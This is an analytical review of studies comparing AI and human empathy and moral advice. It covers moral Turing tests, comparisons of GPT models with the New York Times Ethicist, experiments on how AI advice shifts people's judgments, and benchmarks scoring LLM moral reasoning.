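Some of the benefit may come from telling the story, whoever is listening. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who disclosed something emotional in a 25-minute conversation benefited whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. The breakup trial can't rule out this explanation, because its control group had no conversation.

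### Is empathy without feeling worth less?

Anat Perry, a psychologist and one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, according to a summary by Wenger and colleagues. A friend who listens for an hour could have done something else, and by choosing to listen they show that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing and would respond in the same way to anyone. *Tool or Companion?* describes a related position, that simulated empathy can't be genuine however authentic it looks.

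Michael Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues take the other side in *In praise of empathic AI*. They argue that what matters is whether the person receiving support feels comforted and cared for. People run out of empathy when they are tired, and they favour those they already like. Ong makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, noting that he can text an AI at two in the morning and it will keep replying for as long as he needs.

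People's preference for humans doesn't settle the dispute. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, points out that some people avoid therapy that would help them because they distrust psychologists, and that their distrust doesn't make the therapy worthless. It also argues that a parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts its sincerity. The second example seems to support Perry more than her critics, since the parent's empathy is valuable to the child partly because the parent really does care and will continue to be there.

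Whether an AI can stand in for a human listener depends largely on what someone wants from the conversation. A person who needs to calm down before an exam may lose nothing by talking to a machine. Someone who wants to matter to another person needs a human, however well the AI's reply is worded. That seems to be what participants wanted when they waited just to have a human read their words.

Inzlicht's argument also depends on recipients being better off. There is good evidence that they feel comforted in the moment, but the evidence for lasting wellbeing comes mainly from chatbots designed to treat a particular problem, and the month-long trial found no lasting benefit from general emotional conversation.

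## Moral advice from AI and from people

The claim that AI gives better moral advice than humans can mean that readers rate the advice more highly, that it changes their moral judgments more, or that it is better reasoned. There is fairly good evidence that readers like AI's moral advice. The main experiments on influence can't show whether AI sways people more than a human adviser would, because AI wrote all the advice. Researchers disagree about how to test moral reasoning.

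### Moral Turing tests

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A moral Turing test applies the same standard to questions about right and wrong. But a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which judges choose the more moral answer.

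In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions with GPT-4. They had 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. For each act, they paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 299 American adults, 286 of whom remained in the analysis, compared the pairs without knowing that an AI had written any of the answers.

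Participants could choose either answer or neither. On average, they chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than they chose the student's. GPT-4's lead was about two pairs for agreement and about one for the author's virtue, with no significant difference in compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. It failed the ordinary test because, after learning that an AI had written half of the answers, 80% of participants identified its work more than half the time.

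GPT-4 beat a weak comparison group of students on mostly easy questions. Most people can explain why armed robbery is wrong without expertise, and when both writers reach the obvious verdict, the comparison mainly measures how well they write. A published reply to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. GPT-4's answers were also longer, at 405 characters to the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked it to be brief.

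Aharoni and colleagues had already partly conceded the point. They note that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what an answer means and how good it is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) suggest a cleaner test in *Discerning What Matters*, in which an LLM would rewrite the human answers without changing their reasons. If the rewritten answers scored as well as the AI's own, style would explain the gap.

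Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used harder cases but even older models, two versions of GPT-3.5. Participants identified the author 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer. They agreed more with people's answers to questions without moral stakes, but more with the AI's answers to wrenching dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

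That preference was significant only for the newer version, and it may have come from the verdicts rather than the arguments. Half of the agreement score was based on the yes-or-no answer, and the newer version was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice someone in these dilemmas, a reluctance most people share in the footbridge case.

Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typos and the word "I" predicted who participants thought had written an answer, but not whether they agreed with it. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the style objection, but subtler features, such as an orderly argument or a balanced tone, could still have affected agreement.

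### One newspaper column, two results

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. One reader asked whether he should tell his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, about a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. He had never mentioned it in ten years of marriage.

Two research teams compared Appiah's published advice with AI's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the study, GPT also outscored ordinary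 Americans at explaining moral judgments, though by small margins.

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, the other team, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) of the Wharton business school, compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas. They found no significant difference in how useful raters considered the advice. Some raters scored single replies from 1 to 7, and others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. None of the raters knew who had written each reply.

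| Raters | Appiah's average | GPT-4's average | Chose GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific members | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Across all three groups, raters chose GPT-4's reply 57% of the time, significantly more than half. This is compatible with the tied scores, because choosing between two texts side by side is a more sensitive test than scoring them. A 57% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.25 SD, which is within the 95% interval for the difference in scores (−0.16 to 0.30 SD).

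The two teams' results are therefore more alike than their headlines. The Prolific members in the Wharton study, the group most like Dillion's raters, also favoured the AI when they had to choose. The MBA students and experts showed no clear preference, but Dillion's study had no comparable groups.

The prompt may matter too. To keep differences in style from driving the result, the Wharton team gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and adjusted its instructions until the format matched. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words, compared with his 343. If style gives AI much of its usual advantage in moral ratings, matching the styles should produce a near tie.

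They also asked a different question, and a reply can seem more moral and trustworthy than another without being more useful to the man with the trust fund. Dillion's team also used a newer model that may have seen some of the columns in training, while Wharton's dilemmas all appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

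In a later experiment, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how 642 people responded to the source of the advice. Participants who chose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice picked the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. Another group read both replies with accurate labels and found the AI's more useful 47% of the time. Without labels, the figure was 54%.

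The fall from 54% to 47% isolates the effect of the labels. The rise from 27% to 47% is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would like to ask and the second said which text was more useful. Someone can prefer to ask a person and still think the AI wrote the better reply, just as people chose human empathy even though they rated AI empathy higher.

For four dilemmas, GPT-4 did worse once people had read its advice. One was about whether it's all right to move belongings that people leave on a beach to reserve a spot. On these questions, Appiah told readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

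### Does AI's advice change moral judgments?

In 2022, ChatGPT sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that either answer shifted people's judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

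The same researchers then tested whether the chatbot's arguments were responsible for its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they showed 1,269 people either the whole of one of ChatGPT's old answers or only its recommendation, and asked whether it would be right to push the stranger off the footbridge. They attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

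| Advice people saw | Said pushing was right after advice to push | Said pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

These effects are very large for a few sentences of advice about killing someone. Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice that offers a way out.

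They also found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the moral adviser, but they tested the two columns separately. Taken together, the columns show a gap of about 58 points between people the moral adviser told to push and people it told not to, compared with about 48 points for ChatGPT. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 19 for that 10-point difference, so people may have discounted ChatGPT's advice a little.

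In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday problems rather than runaway-trolley dilemmas, which few people will ever face. In one problem, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 British participants read four sentences of advice on each of six such problems. The advice always favoured either the selfish option or the generous one, and was attributed to either "ChatGPT-4o" or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

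On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but attributing the advice to him didn't make it significantly more influential. The study was small, however, and its figures imply that the difference in influence between the two advisers could have been as large as 13 points in one direction or 9 in the other.

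*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found, in two larger studies with 1,925 people, that advice from ChatGPT and from experts had similar effects. Neither kind of advice influenced every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to influence.

GPT-4o wrote everything attributed to Frederick Shields, who didn't exist. ChatGPT also wrote the moral adviser's answers in Krügel's experiment. Both studies therefore tested whether the adviser's label matters, as Gallegos and colleagues did with political messages. To find out whether AI is more influential than a person, researchers would have to have philosophers, priests or friends write their own advice.

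### Do the reasons matter?

People can follow advice because its reasons convince them, or simply because the adviser gave it, which philosophers call deference. It's usually sensible to defer to a physicist about states of matter, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral only because a friend says so. Someone who does this hasn't understood why eating meat might be immoral, and may not know what to do when another moral question comes up.

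Landes and colleagues tried to find out which of these was happening. In their second study, 490 people first asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers. The researchers had told it to give the others useless ones, and it advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave all the participants sensible-sounding advice on a moral problem that they had already answered.

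The useless version of the chatbot had received very low ratings, but its moral advice was just as influential. People also thought much better of it after reading that advice. They seem to have judged each answer on its own and paid little attention to the chatbot's past performance.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. One group got ordinary reasons, such as that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would probably understand. Another group got the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the problem. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and would feel underappreciated at the lower price.

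Answers became about 7 points more selfish when the advice came with no reasons, but about 7 points more generous when it came with absurd ones. The researchers had not predicted this backfire in their preregistration. Ordinary reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none.

Landes and colleagues conclude from this that people defer to AI on moral questions as long as the advice "seems good enough". That fits the data and agrees with what Krügel's team found about the footbridge dilemma. But the evidence that reasons don't matter is weaker than it first appears. The published averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, and advice without reasons by about 7. The 95% interval for the 3-point difference is roughly −1 to 7, so reasons could have doubled the effect of the advice.

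The "good" reasons were also fairly weak. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the generous advice. It's hard to argue convincingly for breaking a promise to your uncle over $100, and finding that weak reasons add little to a recommendation doesn't show that strong ones would also add little. A fairer test would use generous advice.

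Participants also had nothing at stake. Moving a slider towards the adviser's answer is reasonable in a hypothetical case about somebody else's laptop, but people might weigh the reasons more carefully if they had made the promise themselves.

### Scoring moral reasoning directly

An adviser could be popular and influential but still reason badly. Kilov and colleagues therefore split moral competence into five parts: noticing which features of a situation matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a clear conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. They compared six LLMs with members of the public on 12 published cases. Nearly 600 other people then judged pairs of answers on each part.

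On these cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any part, and every model did better on at least one. But published cases are easier to answer because an author has already removed the irrelevant details and described the rest with words like "steal" or "lie". Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data.

For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases in which the important features sat among irrelevant details and the wording gave fewer moral cues. They analysed the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score β such that

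chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β of A − β of B))

With the public's score set at zero, this gives the chance that a rater would prefer a model's answer to the public's when judging which one better identified what mattered:

| Model | Published cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
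| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

The models no longer beat the public at picking out what mattered once the cases were unfamiliar and cluttered. Three of the six models tied with the public and three did worse. All six tied with the public at explaining why a feature mattered and at reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at recognising missing information.

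Kilov and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that standard tests make the models look better than they are. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different human writers and raters from mostly different countries. If the second group of writers happened to be better, every model would have done worse by comparison. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

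Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, has since argued that researchers underrate the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examine MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers had met only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote essays, which should leave out some of those points to be good.

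When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the philosophers' task, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The models also added many points that the philosophers had missed. Forty-four percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

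They make a good case that the original scores don't show poor reasoning, but a less convincing one that the models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, while Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89%. Because those scores are so close, the test is probably measuring knowledge of what tends to matter in moral dilemmas, which even small models learn from their training data, rather than skill in resolving a particular dilemma.

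The rewriting has a similar problem, since a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet. Some of the philosophers' specific demands may have been fussy, but others may have reflected their expertise. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no humans wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows whether 60% is a good score. They also limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could fail in messier situations, where Kilov's models had trouble.

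Moral judgements can also be tested for consistency, which doesn't require deciding which answer is right. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change LLMs' moral verdicts. People are inconsistent too, and many who would press a button to divert a trolley wouldn't push a stranger in front of it. But they are at least responding to a difference between the acts, whereas the labels are morally irrelevant.

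### Who can judge moral advice?

Most of the evidence in favour of AI comes from paid surveys in which members of the public read a dilemma and two or more answers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a reader who has thought little about a question may reject an answer that Appiah reached after much thought. Good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome, and a rater who dislikes the conclusion may mark down the reasoning.

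Averaging ratings makes this worse. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that it penalises controversial advice, which may be very valuable to the person who needs it. A reply that half the raters score 7 and half score 1 averages 4, so it ranks below a bland reply that everyone scores 5. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback, which probably rewards agreeable answers. Terwiesch adds that a persuasive writer can persuade readers that the advice is good. The ratings may therefore partly measure the same skill that helps AI win political arguments.

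Kilov and colleagues compare the problem to mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their common mistakes, and nobody would call it a good mathematician.

An expert's high rating of moral advice may show only that the advice matches that expert's school of thought, because ethicists have nothing comparable to mathematicians' agreement on what counts as a proof. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and entire ethical frameworks. MedEthEx, an early program that gave moral advice, could learn from only one medical ethicist's verdicts because it had no way to handle disagreement between ethicists.

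The experiments with experts are also inconclusive. In the Wharton study, 11 academics and clergy compared the replies and chose GPT-4's 61 times out of 110. That is too few people to rule out a strong preference in either direction, and most of them knew the researchers. Kilov's lay raters thought professional philosophers' answers were no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may be unable to recognise it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, its scores for the models are suspect too.

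Even when experts disagree, some moral advice is better than other advice. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the man should tell his spouse about the trust fund could still agree that a reply was poor if it ignored the spouse's long hours at work or misstated the law on marital property. Such specific faults are easier to judge than overall quality, and they are roughly what MoReBench's checklists are meant to cover.

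Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the readers who sent in the dilemmas, but the letters were anonymous. Those readers could have reported whether they took the advice and whether they regretted it. Even then, the outcome wouldn't prove whether the advice was right. For example, a marriage could end over the truth about a trust fund even if telling was the right thing to do.
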